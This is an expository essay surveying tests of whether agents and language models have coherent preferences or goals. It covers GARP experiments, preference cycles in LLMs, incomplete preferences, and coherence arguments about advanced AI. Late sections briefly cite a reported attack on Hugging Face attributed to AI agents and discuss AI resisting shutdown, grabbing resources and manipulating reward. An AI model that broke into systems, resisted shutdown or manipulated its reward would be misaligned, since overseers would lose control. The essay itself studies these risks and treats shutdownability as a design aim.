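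| Goes to the nearer end of the row | 4 | 6 |
| Heads for B | 3 | 4.5 |
| Heads for A | 1 | 1.5 |
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 |

The policy with the highest ratio fits the most rankings, but it isn't the one that most clearly pursues a single room. With two steps, the agent that goes to the nearer end even has a reversal, since it ends in A from B and in D from C. The ratio also can't distinguish P from Q, although P consistently avoids ending in C, because both need ties, which random values don't have. Xu, Ngo and Soto suggest including policies that are nearly optimal for the sampled rewards, which would give some credit to policies like these.

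Direct counting doesn't work in larger problems because too few reward functions lead to any given policy. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each source. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from rewards, the ratio is p/(1 − p).

They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each. Moves were deterministic, every state had an action that left the agent where it was, and the discount factor was 0.9. Half the policies were optimal for rewards that the researchers had placed on a random number of moves, and the other half were random. The classifier didn't see the rewards.

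The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state permanently, followed by the number of onward moves available from the states it visited, and then how long it took to enter a repeating loop. Policies that stayed put less and visited states with more onward moves were more likely to have come from rewards. Combining clues raised accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and a small neural network was little more accurate than logistic regression.

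Xu, Ngo and Soto interpret these clues as signs that coherent policies keep their options open and head for distant rewards. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Since every state has an action that leaves the agent in place, a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average. An agent pursuing rewards stays only where staying brings the most reward, so a classifier can spot many random policies without recognising any goal. The results also depended on the environment. When the researchers gave each action random probabilities of leading to different states, 10,000 reward functions produced almost as many different optimal policies, with no policy occurring more than three times, so sampling rewards was hard to distinguish from sampling policies.

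In the comments on the post, Wentworth proposed testing instead whether a policy fits some later goal. A reply sketched a graded version for worlds with several exits. For each pair of exits, there should be a number k such that the agent always takes one unless the other is at least k steps nearer, and these comparisons should rank all the exits. A score could then allow for a few contradictions.

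In a later workshop paper, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) applied the sampling approach to Taxi, a small game in which an agent collects and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on rewards in only 1% of states and 50 on rewards in every state, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. Tests on other policies were inconclusive. In one that bears directly on the preference test, they took policies trained on the normal game and changed 70 to 80 of their moves at random, so that the agent got stuck in loops and no longer fitted any later goal in Wentworth's sense. The classifiers gave the damaged policies about the same scores as the originals.

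They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token and others on one random token per answer. A classifier given the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds of training apart, even in models trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the training left a detectable trace, but not that either kind of model chose more consistently.

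Xu and Rivera compare their measure with one by Vanessa Kosoy, which is based on how much simpler a utility function is than any policy that does at least as well by it. Kosoy's measure gives almost no score to a utility function that rewards whatever the policy does, because such a function has to list the policy's moves and so is about as complicated as the policy. It can give a high score to "End in A" in a large maze, because that utility function is short even if every policy that achieves it is long. But nobody can compute the measure in general, because it requires a search through all utility functions and all computer programs.

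### Experiments with people

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant divided each of 25 budgets between two accounts, knowing that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. The prices varied so that the budget lines often crossed, which gave participants many more chances to violate GARP than two budgets would.

Afriat's index averaged about 0.88, so removing a typical participant's violations would require shrinking the budgets by about 12%. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. This association remained after controlling for other differences between households, which suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

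### Experiments with language models

Early results for language models were close to perfect. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four domains and found an average efficiency index above 0.997 in each, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Each problem had only two goods, and there were fairly few budgets. Andrews accepts that the tests had enough power for their purpose, but expects richer problems to be more demanding. Wen (2025) found that giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

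More recent experiments have looked directly for cycles. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. When a model preferred a to b and b to c, the researchers checked whether it also preferred a to c. Eleven models did so in at least 95.7% of cases, and four of them every time. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so in 85.7% of cases according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 95.7% as the minimum. Random answers would score 50%.

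These figures are corrected for the order of the options. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because most models strongly favoured one position when the two portfolios were identical.

The models did much worse when a third portfolio was added to the menu. It had a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others, so it should not have affected the choice between them. Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stayed the same. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B). For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Such a change does not always reverse the model's ranking, but it can when the options are nearly equal in value.

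Language models that judge other models' answers produce more cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random verdicts would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, or in half of those where the first two verdicts already form a chain. All three judges were more consistent than chance, but a ranking based on their verdicts would sometimes depend on which pairs were compared.

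Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such cycles are just noise around a single ranking. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair several times in both orders and with four wordings.

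If a model has one ranking and its errors are independent and alike for every item, its choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if it chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues compared the observed violations with those in simulated models that had a single ranking plus noise. In nearly all combinations of model and task, noise could not account for the violations. The violations were still significant when they analysed one wording and one order at a time.

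This condition is stricter than having no cycles. A model that chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 60% of the time and x over z 70% of the time violates it, even though the model's majority choices fit the ranking x, y, z. Some of the violations were cycles, however. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

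Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings. Combining them can produce cycles, just as majority voting can when every voter has a consistent ranking. Their mixture model often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. It needed the equivalent of one ranking for Gemma 4 on the car dilemmas, but nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek estimate is less certain because, in simulations, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five.

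Chawla and colleagues interpret this as evidence that language models contain plural preferences. But it also took nearly five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where each question has a correct answer. Those rankings could reflect different ways of guessing rather than different values. As Chawla and colleagues acknowledge, the mixture describes the pattern of choices without showing what produces it.

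The two studies from 2026 that disagree most, on portfolios and on the four comparison tasks, measured different things. A portfolio has two numbers, and the test checked only whether the direction of preference was consistent. Jokes and car dilemmas have many relevant features, and the stricter test also used how often the model made each choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that results of revealed preference tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. It adds that these tests treat a prompt as a budget and a generated text as the chosen bundle, which the original theory was not developed for.

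The portfolio experiment allowed no reasoning, so its scores may understate how consistently the same models would choose if they could reason first. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility in language models, but substantially fewer when the models used more tokens to reason.

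## What a failed test says about the agent

Suppose an agent with one step left stays in room A when it could move to room B, and stays in B when it could move to A. Any final-state utility for which this is optimal has v(A) = v(B), but the agent need not find the two rooms equally good. For example, a couple who can't agree whether to move house will stay wherever they live, even if both have strong views about moving.

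### Six explanations of a reversal

At least six explanations fit what this agent has done so far, and they predict different things in further trials:

| Explanation | What we would expect next |
|---|---|
| The agent is indifferent | It moves for any bonus, however small |
| It can't rank the rooms | It may refuse a small bonus for moving, whichever room it starts in |
| It is attached to wherever it is | It chooses consistently when it starts in neither room |
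| Its tastes changed between trials | Repeating both trials together gives one consistent choice |
| Several people decide | The choices change when one of them leaves |
| It made a mistake | The reversal disappears with practice, higher stakes or more time to think |

Offering a bonus is especially informative, because the result can rule out every utility function, including constant ones. Suppose a coin is worth having in either room, and the agent in A turns down B plus a coin. Then

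v(A) ≥ v(B with a coin) > v(B) ≥ v(A),

which is impossible. So an agent that refuses the coin is not indifferent.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. They might still have no preference if a dollar were added to the egg. But if the choice were between two pots of ten dollars, they would prefer whichever pot had an extra dollar added. Thornley says that the person has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album. Preferences with such gaps are *incomplete*.

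Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok's *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006) shows how to detect gaps in someone's preferences from choices alone, without using money. Suppose someone accepts both x and y when those are the only options. If they are indifferent, x and y should be interchangeable in every other comparison, so if a third option beats x but not y, they are indecisive.

Eliaz and Ok also weakened the usual consistency axiom to allow for indecision. Under their version, the chooser must accept an option y from a menu if, for each option x accepted from that menu, the chooser accepts y from some menu that also contains x. With finitely many options and a choice from every menu, this condition holds exactly when there is a ranking, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, such that the chooser always accepts the options that nothing else on the menu beats. A policy provides less evidence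 because it selects one final state in each situation and doesn't show which others the agent would have accepted.

An agent might also refuse the coin because it is attached to its present room. In *Rational Choice with Status Quo Bias* (2005), Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok model an agent that judges options by several criteria. If it already has something, it considers only alternatives that are at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If there are none, it keeps what it has. If several alternatives qualify, or if it has nothing to begin with, it combines the criteria into a single score and picks the highest-scoring option. Such an agent always stays put if each room is worse than every other room on at least one criterion.

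To test for attachment, we could start the agent in a lobby that opens onto both rooms and make it leave. Masatlioglu and Ok's agent would go to the same room every time, unless the scores tied. An agent that can't rank the rooms might sometimes choose A and sometimes B.

If an agent's tastes changed, its choices should conflict between times, so drawing a separate preference graph for each time should remove the conflicts. This doesn't work for policy P, because it already swaps A and B with one step left. New information can also look like a change of taste. If a bookmaker changes the odds after a private phone call, he will seem to have changed his mind for no reason to anyone who didn't hear the call.

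Choices alone can never rule out the explanation that several people are deciding. Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont (2013) proved this in *Every Choice Function Is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*. For any rule that picks one option from every menu, however erratic, there is a game that produces the same choices, in which players with consistent rankings take turns and each foresees what the later players will do. The same game works for every menu, once we delete the moves that lead to unavailable options.

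Two players are enough to imitate the cookie trader. Ann can take the carrot or let Ben choose between the cookie and the pizza. Ann likes the pizza best, then the carrot, then the cookie. Ben prefers the cookie to the pizza.

- If only the cookie and the carrot are available, Ann takes the carrot, because Ben would have to take the cookie.
- If only the carrot and the pizza are available, Ann leaves the decision to Ben, who has to take the pizza.
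- If only the pizza and the cookie are available, Ben decides and takes the cookie.

These are the cookie trader's three choices. Ann and Ben each have a ranking without ties, but the only utility function that fits their joint choices is constant. An explanation of this kind needs independent support because it can fit any choices. For example, if Ben left and Ann decided everything, she should take the pizza over the cookie.

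Error is just as flexible an explanation unless we assume something about when the agent makes mistakes. Tak and colleagues found that language models violate fewer axioms when they reason for longer, which is what we would expect if the violations were errors. But longer reasoning could also let a model settle a question it had been unable to decide.

James Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, considers a person whose choices seem to form a cycle but who may have regarded the same option as a different thing each time. He suggests asking the person whether they did. If they say they didn't, they are inconsistent by their own account.

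### An agent with two utilities

An agent that can't rank all of its options may still rank some of them. Suppose an agent cares about comfort and company, and has a separate utility for each. It exchanges one option for another only if it gains on both. Its options are X, worth 1 for comfort and 1 for company; X+, worth 2 and 2; and Y, worth 3 and 0.

| The agent has | Someone offers it | Change in comfort | Change in company | What it does |
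|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | +2 | −1 | Keeps X |
| Y | X+ | −1 | +2 | Keeps Y |
| X | X+ | +1 | +1 | Takes X+ |

A single utility that fits these choices must satisfy

v(X) ≥ v(Y) ≥ v(X+) ≥ v(X),

so all three options must have the same value. Yet the agent never gives up X+ for X. Constant utility permits this refusal but doesn't explain it, while the two separate utilities do. By Eliaz and Ok's criterion, the agent has a gap between X and Y, because X+ beats X but not Y.

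No fixed weighted average of the two utilities can explain the agent's choices. If comfort has weight w and company has weight 1 − w, then X is worth 1, X+ is worth 2 and Y is worth 3w. Keeping X rather than switching to Y requires w to be at most 1/3, and keeping Y rather than switching to X+ requires w to be at least 2/3, so the agent in effect uses whichever weights favour what it already has.

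When this agent chooses directly between these options, it never takes a *dominated* one, meaning one that is worse than another available option for both comfort and company. It trades only when it gains in both comfort and company, so no series of trades can leave it worse off than when it started. A policy can therefore fail the test for non-constant utility even though the agent never makes a choice it has reason to regret.

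The result is different if the agent can reach X+ only through Y. Suppose X, Y and X+ are three rooms in a row, and the agent starts in X with two steps left. If it judges one step at a time, it won't enter Y, because it would lose company. It stays in X and ends with 1 and 1 when it could have had 2 and 2.

Short-sightedness alone can also keep an agent in X. An agent with a single utility of 1 in X, 0 in Y and 2 in X+ would stay in X if it looked only one step ahead. If it looked further, it would enter Y because it could go on to X+. The agent with two utilities stays in X even with foresight. It can foresee that it would stay in Y once there, because moving on to X+ would reduce its comfort, and it can't rank Y against X. To reach X+, it must either commit in advance to the whole route or remember in Y why it came.

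### Committees, contracts and gaps

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that agents like this one are common. The usual arguments for a single utility function assume complete preferences. Without that assumption, he pointed out, an agent that nobody can exploit may act like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto over changes. His main example is a financial market. Traders exchange only when both sides expect to gain, but the market as a whole may have no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells a public debate about his views with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Wentworth complains that people who work on AI alignment don't understand the most basic theory of agents.

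A committee can represent any ranking of finitely many options that has gaps but no cycles. The committee has one member for each way of completing the ranking without ties. If the original ranking doesn't put x above y, at least one member ranks y above x and vetoes any change from y to x.

Wentworth himself, with Lorell, gave the best reply to this picture in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Committee members who can foresee future offers often have a reason to give up their vetoes. Suppose our agent is equally likely to hold X and be offered Y, or to hold Y and be offered X+. If it refuses whichever offer comes, it averages 2 for comfort and 0.5 for company. If it accepts, it averages 2.5 and 1. So the comfort and company members both gain by agreeing in advance to accept.

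An agent bound by this agreement acts as if it had a single utility function, such as the plain average of comfort and company, which is 1 for X, 1.5 for Y and 2 for X+. If Y were offered with a probability of 80%, the company member would lose if the agent accepted every offer. But the two members could agree to always accept X+ and to accept Y only a quarter of the time, and each would then gain 0.2 on average.

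The argument assumes that the members have a rough idea of which offers are coming and that it makes sense to average their utilities. It also assumes that they can bind themselves, because an agent that holds X and is offered Y will lose company by accepting, and the company member will then want its veto back. An agent that meets these conditions for one set of offers has settled how to trade comfort against company for those offers only.

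Thornley defends gaps against a different argument. He finds that none of the results people cite as coherence theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Some don't concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete preferences. Separate *money-pump* arguments are meant to show that an agent with gaps can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley replies that these arguments rest on further assumptions that may be false.

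The money pump against gaps, which Thornley traces to Ruth Chang (1997), works on an agent that swaps freely between options it can't rank. It could trade X+ for Y and then Y for X, losing 1 on each count. Thornley's rule prevents this by forbidding the agent to choose anything it considers strictly worse than an option it previously turned down. After giving up X+ for Y, it would refuse X. He shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can foresee its own later choices.

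Whether the rule helps an agent that starts in X, with X+ two rooms away, depends on what counts as turning an option down. On a narrow reading, the agent may stay in X, because it can't move directly from there to X+ and so never turns X+ down. On a broader reading, it turns down X+ whenever it lets X+ go out of reach. If it stayed in X for the first step, it would then have to move to Y, which is not worse than X+. The broader reading prevents dominated outcomes, but the agent has to remember what it could have reached earlier. Its next move then depends on more than the current room and time, which a policy doesn't allow.

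The rule doesn't address Wentworth and Lorell's argument, which concerns averages. An agent that refuses both offers in their argument obeys Thornley's rule and never ends with a dominated option. But before it knows which offer will come, a plan to accept has a higher average on both its utilities. Thornley could reply that the agent should choose a plan that no other plan beats on both averages, and stick to it. If the agent may randomise, every such plan maximises some weighted average of comfort and company. Someone who saw only what the agent did under the plan could then fit a single utility to its behaviour, even though its preferences were still incomplete. The agent might have been unable to rank that plan against many others, and might pick a different one tomorrow.

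One commenter on Thornley's post said its title was wrong, because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a realistic example of a highly capable, economically useful system that has gaps in its preferences but doesn't seem foolish.

Designers may want an agent to have gaps in its preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Under further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely, so it doesn't resist being switched off. It can still pursue goals effectively because it has preferences between runs of the same length. If it adopted a contract that ranked long runs against short ones, it would lose the property its designers wanted.

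### From consistency to goals

Thornley was responding to an argument about advanced AI. Its premises are the supposed theorems and the claim that sufficiently advanced systems won't pursue dominated strategies, and its conclusion is that we will be able to represent such systems as maximising expected utility. People who make the argument usually add that these systems are likely to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

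Shah had already disputed this last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He argued that any policy maximises a utility function that rewards whatever the policy does, so maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has goals. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. None of them pursues a goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit them. He agrees that nobody would build a highly intelligent system of this kind, but that is an empirical claim about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from a theorem.

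Restricting utility to final states rules out only some of these agents. In the four rooms, policy Q, a fair model of the twitching robot, fails the test. But suppose the only action whose name starts with the letter A is "aim left", which leaves an agent in room A where it is. The agent that always takes this action heads for room A and stays there, so it passes even the test for a utility without ties. With one step left, most random policies also pass the weaker test. The restriction makes the test informative, but an agent can still pass without caring where it ends.

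Shah made a related point in a later comment. In a world without chance, where an AI can predict exactly what will happen, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires little more than that the AI's preferences be transitive. If AI would be dangerous even in such a world, an argument for that danger needs some premise besides transitivity. The four rooms are a world of this kind.

Several replies accept Shah's logic but not the importance he gives it. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. A reviewer of Shah's post interprets Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right model for it. Ngo concludes that Shah is broadly correct but that the issue is more complicated than Shah suggests.

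Another commenter objected that a policy that was effectively random over all possible histories would need a lookup table larger than the universe, so any system people can build must have some structure. Shah answered that people could still build a robot that twitches at random. Requiring a policy to be simple enough to build therefore rules out most arbitrary policies, but the remaining ones may still lack goals.

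Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. She also points out that coherence constrains an agent in combination with its actual preferences and beliefs, so some behaviour would be a mistake for an agent with a particular goal even if another goal would justify it. AI Impacts likewise concludes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour, but that there may be some pressure towards it.

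Such a pressure could work on the agent that cares about comfort and company, because its own preferences give it a reason to adopt an agreement that makes it act on a single utility function. The twitching robot has no reason to change, because nothing is better or worse for it. So the pressure applies only to agents that already care about something. It also doesn't determine what they end up pursuing, since any weight on comfort between 1/3 and 2/3 would lead the first agent to accept both offers in Wentworth and Lorell's argument.

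A commenter on Grace's post doubted that we can tell which agents already care about something without relying on their behaviour. Grace had suggested in a footnote that a preference might be whatever tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. The commenter was sympathetic to this definition, because nobody yet knows enough about how minds work to define preferences another way. But if we have to infer preferences from behaviour, Shah's objection applies again, because many different preferences fit the same behaviour.

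### Caring about distant outcomes

Wentworth and Lorell answer Shah by limiting what the utility may be about. They argue that if an incoherent system maximises any utility, that utility must mostly concern things close to the system's own actions. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to behave, at least approximately, as if it maximised a utility over distant outcomes. On this view, short-range objectives dominate the behaviour of an agent that fails the test for final-state utility.

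This conclusion is too strong for agents with gaps. An agent that cares only about comfort and company at the end has no short-range objectives. But in the row of three rooms it stays wherever it is, which is optimal only for constant utility. Its failure might come from a veto between two long-range objectives. The failure does imply that the agent isn't reliably steering according to any single ranking of final states.

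One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post objected that their theorem assumes most of what it should prove. Coherence theorems usually start with preferences and prove that, under certain assumptions, a utility function represents them. Wentworth and Lorell instead start with a utility function over outcomes and ask which policies are optimal for it. Wentworth replied that his earlier essay, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, fills part of this gap. It argues that optimising some part of the world is equivalent to maximising some utility function over that part. The theorem then adds an agent whose choices do the optimising.

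The commenter accepted this, saying they had misunderstood the scope of the post, but raised a separate objection. They said that unless we limit ourselves to some interesting set of resources, we can redescribe any short-sighted maximiser as a long-term one. Wentworth disagreed, because the theorem needs only a notion of what is far away in space and time, which assumes much less than a list of resources. The commenter replied that the problem is more general. Every system affects distant parts of the world, and one can always choose a description in which exactly those effects are the target, so whether a system optimises anything would then depend on the description.

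The commenter is right about a single run, since we can always call the room where the run ended the target. But as a whole policy in the four rooms, Q is optimal only for the trivial target that includes every room. This result depends on a fixed list of final states, and Q would pass if we added enough history to them. So once we have described a particular kind of distant outcome, we can use the theorem to test the claim that an agent pursues it, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent will.

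The same commenter asked why we should expect an advanced AI to care about outcomes people recognise. Wentworth had earlier answered that developers will train systems to use familiar resources efficiently, because developers care about those resources and can easily measure their use. The commenter agreed that training would shape a system's preferences, but thought that preferring more of a resource was far from being dedicated to maximising it. Many incomplete rankings are consistent with the preferences that training encourages.

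In 2026, a commenter under Shah's post argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour, does turn systems that choose arbitrarily into ones that choose consistently. Someone who pays a penny for each trade around a cycle of fruits loses money, as Omohundro's traveller does on taxis. A training process that scores later outcomes will penalise such circular strategies, and the same applies to biological organisms. A system could in theory value the circular trades themselves, but the commenter expected training to eliminate that preference.

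As evidence, the commenter cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents in its August 2026 technical report. The commenter argued that systems with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to break in. The attack shows that the agents could carry out a long plan, but on its own it doesn't show that one utility function would explain what they would have done in other situations.

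A reply divided the argument into two parts. The first must show that the agent cares about outcomes. The second says that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will pursue them in dangerous ways, for example by acquiring resources. On this reading, Shah's point was only that the argument needs both parts. The reply's writer accepted that training can make an agent care about outcomes, particularly when developers reward answers that a program can check. The writer expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but says that no theorem guarantees this, and regards the possibility that they won't as important for making AI safe.

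Training on outcomes would explain why a system passes the test. If reward depends on the final room and differs between rooms, Q can't earn the highest available reward from every state. But training covers only the situations that arise during it. The agent that first went to the nearer end of the row made no mistake on any run that began at the start, but it would have made one if restarted in B with one step left. Training on outcomes is therefore stronger evidence about behaviour in familiar situations than about the whole policy.

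Developers can also reward things other than outcomes. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* describes a trading agent that does what a profit-maximising agent would do whenever that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This agent maximises a utility function over actions, so it isn't inconsistent, even though it sometimes gives up profit. Another example is a chess program that considers only legal moves. It plays far better than any human without trying to gain anything outside the game.

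The essay treats the choice between such agents and pure outcome-maximisers as a practical one. Feedback on results is often easier to give than feedback on whether an action was acceptable. A trading firm, for example, knows its profits every day, while courts take much longer to decide whether a trade was legal. One could train an outcome-maximiser first and then train a second agent to imitate it within limits, though this might roughly double the cost. MONA, another method, rewards an agent for the current step and for an overseer's approval of its actions, which reduces the incentive to plan several steps ahead to manipulate its reward. The essay leaves open how to tell whether preferences about actions would survive as a system became more capable, and says that behavioural tests would not be enough for very advanced systems.
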